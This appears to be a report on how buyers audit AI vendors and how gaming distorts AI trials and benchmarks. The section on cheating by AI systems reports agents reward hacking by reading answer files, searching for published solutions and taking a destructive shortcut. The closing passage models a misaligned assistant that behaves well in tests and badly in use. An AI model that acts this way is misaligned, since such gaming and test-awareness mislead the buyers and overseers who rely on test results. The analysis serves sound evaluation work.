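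Announcing what it will check can sometimes work better for a buyer than the secrecy that defenders of hidden tests recommend. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares police who hide along a road with police who announce where they are. Announcing concentrates the deterrent in a few places, while hiding spreads it over the whole road, where it may be too weak to stop anyone from speeding.

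For example, suppose an assistant handles ten kinds of tax question, the vendor can save $60,000 by skimping on any one of them, and the buyer can check only two. If the buyer keeps its choice secret, each kind has a 20% chance of being checked. With a penalty of $400,000 for each fault, the vendor expects to lose $80,000 by skimping on any kind, which is more than it saves, so secrecy protects all ten. With a penalty of $200,000, it expects to lose only $40,000, so it skimps on everything. Announcing the two kinds would at least protect those two. A buyer that can impose only small penalties may therefore do better to announce that it will check the questions where mistakes do the most harm.

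Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend this theory to many claimants at once. They have welfare applicants and borrowers in mind, but the model also fits vendors that claim payment for a particular level of service. A false claim to level *k* is worth

pay(*k*) − *pₖ* × pen(*k*)

where pay(*k*) is the payment, *pₖ* is the chance of an audit, and pen(*k*) is the penalty. The buyer announces its audit rates, and the vendors then respond. If several responses are equally good for them, Das and colleagues assume that they choose the one that is worst for the buyer.

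In one of their examples, restated in terms of vendors and dollars, half the vendors supply a basic service and half a premium one. The buyer pays $10,000 for the basic service, which is worth $30,000 to it, and $20,000 for the premium service, which is worth $40,000. A basic service sold as premium is worth nothing to the buyer. An audit costs $10,000, and the penalty for a false premium claim is $40,000. A basic vendor earns more by lying unless the buyer audits at least 25% of premium claims.

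If the buyer audits 26%, every vendor tells the truth and the buyer gains an average of $18,700 per vendor. At 24%, every basic vendor claims to be premium and the gain drops to $2,400. The two extra percentage points cost only about $100 per vendor. The threshold in this example is 25%, but real buyers have to guess theirs, so they should lean toward auditing too much. The example has no exact optimum because, for any rate above 25%, a slightly lower one also works and costs a little less. A rate of exactly 25% fails because vendors that are indifferent between lying and telling the truth may lie.

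Das and colleagues prove that larger penalties and cheaper audits can only help the buyer, provided that audits never accuse an honest vendor. They also find that, under certain assumptions, a buyer gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the claims. One assumption is that there are too many claimants for any single one to affect the overall pattern. The result is therefore more useful to an agency such as GSA, which buys from many vendors, than to a tax department that buys from one. GSA could publish simple audit rates and randomize only the choice of whom to audit.

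### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All of this assumes that auditors report what they find. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested that assumption in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Certain polluting plants there had to commission environmental audits for the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor that reported bad news risked losing a client.

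The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues assigned about half of them at random to a new system that changed several things together:

- The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a step known as a back-check.
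- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent readings showed that 59% did. Many of the false reports gave figures just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The change appeared even among auditors who worked under both systems, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character.

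The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which stood to lose the most if the regulator acted. In terms of the deterrence condition, honest reports raised *p*, and they changed behavior where *L* was already large. Because the new system made all its changes at once, the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks had the largest effect.

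Six AI companies are about to create something like Gujarat's old system. Officials from President Trump's AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for missing the date. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

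Each company will hire its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat results don't prove that these auditors will mislead anyone. An auditor with many other clients may care more about its reputation, and a false report about a famous model could badly damage it. But ordinary auditors in Gujarat also had reputations, and the regulator could have checked their work.

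Buyers of AI systems should also be careful about relying on these audits, because they cover safety rather than the quality of a particular service. Buyers could apply the Gujarat reforms by paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them to vendors at random. GSA could pay for such audits of federal contracts, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already helps GSA with testing, could repeat a sample of them.

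Back-checks of AI audits would be harder than in Gujarat. Two engineers who measure the same chimney on the same day should get similar readings, but two auditors who write their own questions for a tax assistant may get different scores even if both are careful and honest. The second auditor would need to rerun the first one's questions on the same version of the system, then try new ones to see whether the first set was too easy. Random assignment of auditors works only if enough of them understand the systems and have no business with the developers.

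### The right to test

A vendor can keep the chance of detection near zero by forbidding the buyer to test the system. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI platform when it noticed that the terms prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school, which had AI governance experts on its faculty and a standing committee on AI, got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school had more bargaining power than it expected, or that the vendor had left a standard clause in its form agreement. A less attentive buyer would have signed away its ability to audit.

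Ho and colleagues argue that buyers should evaluate AI systems throughout their use rather than once before adoption. Benchmarks use fixed questions, so they miss the effects of real users, hostile inputs, and later changes in the model or the data. Short pilots and demonstrations share some of these weaknesses. Ho and colleagues would combine pilots with randomized trials, quality checks and performance measurement, and spend more on evaluating systems that can do more harm. They contend that US agencies don't need a new law to begin, because existing laws on government performance, evidence and procurement already give them the authority. The harder problems are finding evaluators who are independent of the people whose work they judge, and the money to pay them.

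Independence is also a problem inside the buyer's organization, because an official who chose a vendor may not welcome evidence that the choice was poor. Private companies may also test too little. Ho and colleagues mention a leading law firm that spent more than a year piloting an AI assistant, apparently without rigorous measures of how much it improved productivity or profits.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI to federal agencies. M-25-21, on using AI, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems under realistic conditions before deployment, have an independent reviewer within the agency examine each system's impact assessment, and monitor the system afterwards. M-25-22, on buying AI, calls for quality-assurance surveillance plans, which set measurable outcomes and give government staff a more active role in checking them.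 Contracts must also allow agencies to do the testing that OMB requires. Ho and colleagues describe the Biden and Trump administrations' memoranda on buying AI as the most concrete and performance-focused techniques for governing AI in current federal law, but still consider them incomplete.

A surveillance plan lets a buyer enforce a trial result. For a tax assistant, the plan might require at least 95% accuracy each quarter on 400 randomly chosen answers scored by department staff. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would fall below that minimum by chance in roughly half the quarters, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The buyer should either penalize only larger shortfalls or expect vendors to raise their prices to cover penalties for chance failures.

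### What the GSA clause adds

GSA's contract clause on AI gives federal buyers more specific rights. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA published a draft in March 2026 and revised it in June. The final version took effect on October 19 as a deviation from GSA's regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. It applies to purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a large language model is an important feature and handles government data. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, so it should override a ban on testing like the law school's.

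Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, and Will describe the terms that matter most for audits.

| Subject | Right or duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as users receive it | The vendor owes only its best efforts to provide tools for this |
| Harmful changes | The vendor must report a material loss of performance, truthfulness or safeguards within seven days | The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change |
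| Replacement models | The vendor must offer the old and new models side by side for 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | The vendor owes only reasonable efforts |
| Records | The vendor must summarize which models and sources an agentic system used and which steps it took | The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records |
| Suspension | The government may stop using the model at any time | None reported |
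| Termination for cause | The vendor can owe the cost of decommissioning the system | The most it can owe for this is 25% of the affected order |

The right to test the system that users receive is especially valuable because vendors often give buyers a separate connection for testing, and a good result there doesn't show what users are getting. The vendor's records could also expose an unannounced switch to a smaller model, if they show which model was used. A buyer could make such records a condition of payment and ask for a sample during the trial.

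The duty to report harmful changes may have little effect on a vendor that never tests its updates, because the vendor may never find any. Diligent testing could put an honest vendor at a disadvantage, because it would report more faults than a careless rival. The government can correct this by running its own benchmarks and treating unreported faults more harshly than disclosed ones. Zava makes the related point that the 30-day window does little for a buyer that has no tests of its own to run.

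If a vendor builds on another company's model and that company retires it, the vendor must pass on the retirement notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide access to the successor. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on November 30. A government customer could have learned of this a week into the 61-day notice period.

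The financial remedies are modest. On a $1m order, the 25% cap limits the vendor's liability for decommissioning to $250,000. If the vendor could save $60,000 by degrading the service and had a 10% chance of getting caught, deterring it would take a potential loss of at least $600,000. The other $350,000 would have to come from canceled work, other damages or lost future sales. Suspension may add to the loss, but only if the vendor's pay depends on use.

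### Vendors' objections

Much of the dispute over the clause concerned who should be responsible for a model that one company makes and another sells. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, told GSA that it was irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of a third party's model, and urged the agency to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the June draft would impose duties on publishers of open models who might never receive government data. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, said its members could not compel model providers to disclose as many intermediate steps as the draft required. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports these objections, which were among more than 75 comments.

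The vendors have a fair point, because a penalty deters only if it falls on someone who can prevent the fault. But a vendor chooses the model and can negotiate notice periods with its developer, which a government customer usually can't do. A vendor that faces no penalty has little reason to choose a dependable developer. A sensible compromise would hold vendors responsible for what they can control, such as testing each new version before passing it on, and excuse faults that reasonable tests would have missed.

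GSA moved partly in this direction. The final clause passes duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and calls for the main contractor to use its "best efforts" in vetting them. The June draft had already dropped a provision that would have let the government use a contractor's system for any lawful purpose, according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also introduced the cap on decommissioning costs and required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. That chance protects vendors from hasty decisions, but it can also weaken deterrence. If a vendor can restore the better model without penalty whenever the buyer complains, it can gain by degrading the service until then. Requiring the vendor to repay the buyer for the period of poor service would remove that gain.

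The final clause is tougher in one respect. The June draft allowed the government to suspend use of a model until the vendor had dealt with its performance problems, while the final version lets the government suspend use at any time.

GSA also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which commenters had called vague. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. An unclear standard, like an inaccurate check, leaves vendors that do good work unsure of passing. It also lets officials punish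 vendors for reasons unrelated to quality.

State governments have further to go. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzes AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classifies 77% of their provisions as boilerplate, 5.3% as addressing transparency, and 2.4% as addressing fairness or accountability. The analysis doesn't separately count rights to test or penalties for poor performance, so it is only indirect evidence about audits. Some of the contracts last a decade or more. States also often adopt terms that another state has negotiated, which saves them the cost of a new competition, but many buyers can end up lacking the same rights.

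## How much gaming changes who wins AI trials

Audits and penalties can hold a winner to the performance it showed in the trial, but they can't give the buyer a better system that lost. Whether gaming makes the better system lose depends on how evenly it raises the rivals' scores. Suppose three vendors enter a trial in which chance doesn't affect the scores.

| System | Latent quality | Score if gaming adds 6 points to each | Gain from uneven gaming | Score with uneven gaming |
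|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 88 | 2 | 84 |
| B | 79 | 85 | 3 | 82 |
| C | 75 | 81 | 10 | 85 |

If gaming inflates all scores equally, the buyer still chooses A, though A will perform 6 points below its score. If it inflates them unequally, the buyer chooses C and gives up 7 points of quality. C wins only if its gain from gaming exceeds A's by more than the quality gap between them, so the buyer's loss can't exceed the difference in gains, which is 8 points here. When rivals are close in quality, a little gaming can change the winner, but the buyer loses little.

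How often gaming changes the winner depends on how much gaming varies between vendors compared with how much quality varies. If quality and the gain from gaming are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations *q* and *g*, the chance that the worse of two systems wins is arctan(*g*/*q*)/π. The table sets *q* at 4 points.

| Standard deviation of the gain from gaming | Chance that the worse system wins | Average quality lost when it does |
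|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 0.9 points |
| 2 points | 15% | 1.6 points |
| 4 points | 25% | 2.6 points |
| 8 points | 35% | 3.5 points |

The average amount of gaming doesn't affect these figures. They would be lower if the best vendors were also the best at gaming, and higher if weak vendors gamed more because they were further behind.

### Private testing on Arena

The most detailed evidence on selection gaming comes from Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied the site, then called Chatbot Arena, by combining records of about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 to work out which companies were testing unreleased models. Meta had 27 private variants there shortly before it released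 Llama 4, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

A provider could test several variants privately and release only the one that scored best. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants this way raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a model with a 50-point lead wins 57% of the time. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model many places in the ranking. When Hays and colleagues studied the site, about 56 points separated the first model from the 20th.

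Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The company, which ran the site, said that private testing gains only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades to zero as new users vote. It objected that the original simulation used an arbitrary variance, and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It also said any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for.

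The two estimates conflict less than they appear to. If variants differ only in luck, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 scores will be about 14 points too high on average, which is close to LMArena's figure. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, a provider would need either fewer than 200 votes for each or variants that differ in how much voters like them. Scoring the chosen variant on new votes removes the gain from luck, but not any gain from a real difference in popularity.

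LMArena considers that second kind of gain good, because a benchmark should help providers find their best model. That is reasonable if the voters want what the buyer wants, but a tax department might need the more accurate of two answers when voters preferred the friendlier one. LMArena is right that identical copies of a model can be expected to have overlapping margins of error, but a provider still gains from this noise if it can publish the copy that happened to score higher.

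Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

Private tests also give providers data they can use to prepare. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. Old questions are useful because users repeat them. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

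"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports an experiment with three versions of a small model that differed only in whether data from LMArena made up none, 30% or 70% of their training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, their win rates against a rival model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site. The experiment is still fairly good evidence that a vendor with more of a test's data can improve greatly on that test without improving on another.

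Arena had changed its rules by April 2026, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Providers may still test several variants privately and receive the results, but Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. This addresses scores inflated by luck, but not variants that suit Arena's voters better than they suit other users. Arena also still shares conversations from the private tests with providers. Requiring each provider to name its best variant in advance, as in the rule Hays and colleagues propose, would go further.

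### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. Users were confused because they didn't find it better than lower-ranked models, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made clearer that the version it entered was customized "to optimize for human preference". The site added the released version to the leaderboard and tightened its policies.

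Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites this as an admission of manipulation.

Meta's entry combined all three kinds of gaming. The company had tested many variants, tuned one to please voters, and released a different one. Even if the tuned version deserved second place, buyers who relied on the ranking would have been misled, because they could not get that version. Under Arena's current rules, a provider that previews a model on the site just before its release must confirm in writing that the previewed and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

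The episode is a clear case of unequal inflation, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. It was discovered partly because many people could download the released model and compare its performance with the ranking. In a private trial, only the buyer has both the trial result and the delivered system.

### How many topics a vendor must train on

Preparation can also change who wins a conventional test, in which every system answers the same questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many parts of a test a developer would have to train on to put its model first. The calculation assumes that training on a part raises the model's score there to 100% and changes nothing else.

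If the test ranks models by average score, the developer can train on the parts where its model has the most room to improve until the total gain covers the gap in the average multiplied by the number of parts. Suppose a test covers 20 tax topics, the leader averages 85% and a challenger averages 80%. The challenger has to gain 20 × 5, or 100 points in total, to catch up. If it scores 60% on each of its three weakest topics, raising those scores to 100% gains 120 points and puts it ahead.

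Gordienko and colleagues compared this method with three other ways of ranking models. One ranks models by their median score. Another puts a model first if it does at least as well as every rival on half the parts or more. The third, the mean win rate, is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each part, averaged over all parts. They tested all four methods on published results for 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test.

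| Ranking rule | MMLU subjects a typical model must train on | BIG-Bench Hard tasks a typical model must train on | Models that could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 | 13 of 24 | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 of 57 | 12 of 24 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 of 57 | 12 of 24 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 of 57 | 22 of 24 | 0.49% |

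A typical model needs a lot of training to reach first place, so a mediocre vendor can't easily win a broad test by preparing for a small part of it. The last column makes gaming look harder than it would usually be in a real trial, because most of the 4,507 models were far behind the leader, while buyers usually hold trials among vendors that are already competitive. Of the 22 models on MMLU, 14% could have come first under average scoring after training on five subjects or fewer.

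Assuming perfect scores after training also favors the developer. In practice, leaked questions may help only partly, and training on them can make a model worse at other things. But cost is little protection, because Haupt and colleagues found that a developer can fine-tune on an example cheaply. Training on more topics mostly increases the risk of getting caught. Gordienko and colleagues also proved that the cheapest topics to train on can be extremely hard to compute under the mean win rate, but standard software solved the problem exactly for both of these tests.

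Buyers should hesitate before switching to the mean win rate because it ignores the size of each win. A vendor that is slightly better on most topics and terrible on the rest can come first. The ranking of two vendors can also change when a third enters. HELM, the collection of tests mentioned earlier, used average scores for a new set of tests in 2025, partly because the mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison. A buyer with two or three vendors could rank them by both average score and mean win rate, then look more closely if the rankings differ.

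This analysis shows how much training it would take to change a ranking, and other evidence suggests that some developers do cheat. DebugML reports that its tool for searching large collections of AI agents' logs found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark. Developers can also have unequal access to a test without any proof of cheating. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test that it used to promote its o3 model in 2024, and promised only verbally not to train on the problems, according to Branford and Kraft. The equivalent in a purchase would be a buyer giving one vendor sample questions months before its rivals.

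### Cheating by the AI system

An AI system can also raise its own score without the vendor's help. This matters more now that buyers are testing agents, which carry out tasks on a computer and can sometimes find the answers or tamper with the scoring, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

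If an automated check accepts cheats as solutions, the worse agent can win a trial. An agent that solves 65 of 100 tasks honestly and passes one more by cheating would lose, 66 to 75, to an agent that solves 45 honestly and passes 30 by cheating. Unlike luck, the winner's habit of cheating may continue in use. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. A buyer whose trial rewards such shortcuts may choose the system most likely to cause damage at work.

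Gray Swan's rates don't translate directly into higher scores, because they include actions that cross a boundary without fooling any check, and a buyer's tasks may offer fewer chances to cheat. If all the candidates had rates close to Astra's, cheating would hardly affect the result.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured the effect on scores more directly by auditing every run of 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks, such as breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer files from the test's software. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 26.1% without cheating. This inflation could change the ranking because it was uneven. One model never cheated under the basic instructions, while cheating multiplied other models' scores by as much as five.

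With the strictest instructions not to cheat, the overall rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But stricter instructions made four models cheat more, and eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. A buyer that relies on a warning may therefore change which systems benefit from cheating without making the comparison fair. Reading the logs and counting only honest solutions would be safer.

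Estimates of how often models cheat depend heavily on the tasks and on how carefully someone looks. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of security tasks, according to Kouremetis. Human reviewers confirmed the cases NIST reported, but NIST warned that its search could have missed others. The evaluation organization METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode test, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). A low cheating rate on someone else's test is therefore weak evidence that a system won't cheat on the buyer's test.

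Cheating may vary more from trial to trial when agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, which were told that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. If a vendor enters a team of agents, the team could therefore cheat very little or most of the time, depending on what one agent happens to do early on.

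### When rankings hold up

The best-known evidence that gaming matters little dates back to 2019, when Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. During each contest, contestants could submit models repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, but not on the part that decided the final ranking. If they had mostly been fitting their models to quirks in the first part, their scores should have dropped on the second. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of this in most contests.

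Qiu and colleagues' more recent work on Kaggle supports the same conclusion, since mechanical tuning was associated with almost no improvement in final accuracy. These studies suggest that contestants can tune heavily without ruining a ranking, as long as they see only their scores and the final test data stay secret.

However, both parts of a Kaggle test usually come from the same source, so comparing scores on them can show whether a system was fitted to particular examples, but not whether it was prepared for the wrong kind of work. The contests also predate chatbots trained on much of the internet, which may include the test questions, and agents that can search for the answers.

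A buyer can run its own version of the comparison by retesting the top two systems on a fair number of new questions. If both systems answer about 90% of questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of roughly 4 points with 100 questions and 2 points with 400. In the earlier example, a 100-question test could show that C's score was inflated if most of its 10-point gain disappeared, but it couldn't reliably separate A from B.

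### A simulation of public and hidden tests

Hiding the questions should make scores a better guide to what users get. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, using a simulated market with six AI providers, 51 customer groups, a regulator, investors and news media. Each provider has a level of ability in six areas, including reasoning, knowledge, coding and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus noise. Customers care about the same abilities but weight them differently. Over 40 simulated months, providers see their scores, guess what the benchmarks reward and decide where to invest.

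Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matches best. They ran their simulated market ten times with a language model making decisions for the providers, regulator and investors, and 50 times with simple rules making them. With the language model, switching from public to hidden tests narrowed the gap on ten of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With simple rules, the switch narrowed the gap on nine and widened it on four.

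In the simulation, a hidden test gives slightly different weights to the six abilities. Suppose a provider scores 80 in reasoning and 60 in knowledge. A public clinical test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35 produces a score of 67. If the hidden version weights them equally, the score rises to 70 because reasoning, where the provider was already stronger, counts for more. The higher score doesn't mean that the provider serves doctors any better.

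The change in weights explains nearly all of the result. When Dave and colleagues hid the tests but kept the public weights, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of the runs. In the runs with simple rules, the different weights accounted for at least 93% of the change in the gap, while changes in what providers invested in accounted for very little. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a hidden test needs the right mix of questions more strongly than the claim that secrecy discourages gaming. Truong and colleagues had already warned, in their theory of hidden tests, about tests that leave out important work.

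A narrower gap also doesn't mean the right system wins. If a hidden test lowers every score by 5 points, the gap shrinks but the ranking doesn't change.

Dave and colleagues say their simulation is meant to generate hypotheses and doesn't predict any real market. They chose the benchmarks' weights themselves and inferred the customers' needs from limited evidence. When they counted only customers who care a lot about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction. The model covers markets where public leaderboards drive decisions, and they say it is unclear whether the mechanism applies when buyers run their own pilots, as California did.

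### Which trials are most exposed

Gaming seems most likely to change the winner when agents are passed or failed automatically, especially if nobody reads the logs. Evidence from such trials shows that gaming inflates some systems' scores much more than others', and the buyer may end up with a system that keeps cheating after the trial. The risk is also high in trials that reuse public questions or give one vendor more data than the others, because they reward preparation and give some vendors more opportunity to prepare.

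Votes and user comments are harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions, but a vendor can still tune its system to be likable. This is a danger in pilots like California's, where SymSoft collected staff comments on its own assistant. Comments on an answer's helpfulness are most useful when someone has also checked the answer against the tax manual.

A trial is much harder to game if each vendor submits one entry and the buyer scores it on new questions from across the buyer's own work. The winner may still depend on luck when the leading systems are close, as they often are now, but the buyer will then lose little by picking the second-best.

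## Whether a trial can look the same as real use

Scoring one entry on new questions protects the buyer only if the vendor and the AI system behave after the trial as they did during it. Good conduct in the trial carries over to ordinary work if neither can tell the two apart, but if either can, a good result may be a poor guide to later use. Regulators and inspectors faced this problem long before anyone bought AI systems, and the gaps they found between tests and real use range from very small to very large.

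### Cars, hospitals and energy reports

Volkswagen sold cars that could recognize an official emissions test. Their software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emissions controls fully on when these readings matched the federal test procedure and ran them at reduced strength in normal driving. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 US vehicles were involved, and on the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard.

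Road tests exposed the cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on California highways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the standard for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while the third usually met it. But both high emitters passed in the California regulator's laboratory, emitting roughly half the standard or less. One of them also met the standard on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on, so a road test that covered only easy driving would have missed much of the problem.

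Those results prompted an official investigation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done, according to the California Air Resources Board's notice *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. It later agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. Other manufacturers may have done something similar. The ICCT reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before regulators there introduced on-road testing in 2017, and found suspicious emissions in 77–100% of tests and vehicle averages.

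The software needed only a few simple signals to recognize the test because the test followed a fixed, public procedure. An AI vendor may need even fewer, since the account name is enough to identify a trial that the buyer runs through a separate account.

People can't prepare for the date of a surprise inspection, but they know about it once it starts. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, doesn't announce the dates of its visits. Among Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, 7.03% of those admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for patient differences, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

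The two groups of patients were similar and the number of admissions hardly changed, so hospital staff probably worked differently while inspectors were watching. The data don't show what staff did differently, and rates of infection and several other complications didn't change significantly. The effect is far smaller than Volkswagen's, perhaps because a hospital can't switch its quality on and off as software can.

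A pilot can mislead even when everyone behaves as usual. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied reports that the company Opower mails to households, comparing their energy use with their neighbors'. Electric utilities tested the reports in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. The reports cut electricity use by an average of about 1.7% at the first ten sites, but only 1.26% at the next 101. When Allcott predicted the later results from the first ten sites, the predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, even after adjusting for differences between the households. Errors of that size would overstate the first-year savings from a national program by $560–920 million.

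Utilities in environmentally minded areas adopted the program sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also started with heavy users, who had more to save. None of this involved cheating. Allcott describes a similar pattern in surgery. Two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found the operation fairly effective, its use nearly doubled, but death rates at hospitals outside the trials were significantly higher.

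An agency that pilots an AI assistant in its most enthusiastic office should expect weaker results in its other offices. It can avoid much of this problem by choosing the trial offices or staff at random. A favorable site can also distort the choice of vendor if one system depends more than its rival on skilled or enthusiastic users.

### The testing and deployment game

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out what tests can reveal about a system that acts strategically. A system can do this without desires or understanding, as long as it behaves as if it were choosing whatever best served some goal, as Volkswagen's software did.

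In one example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it catches no harmful act, uses the assistant 10,000 times. A harmful act here is writing code with a security hole. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it favors harmful acts in real use.

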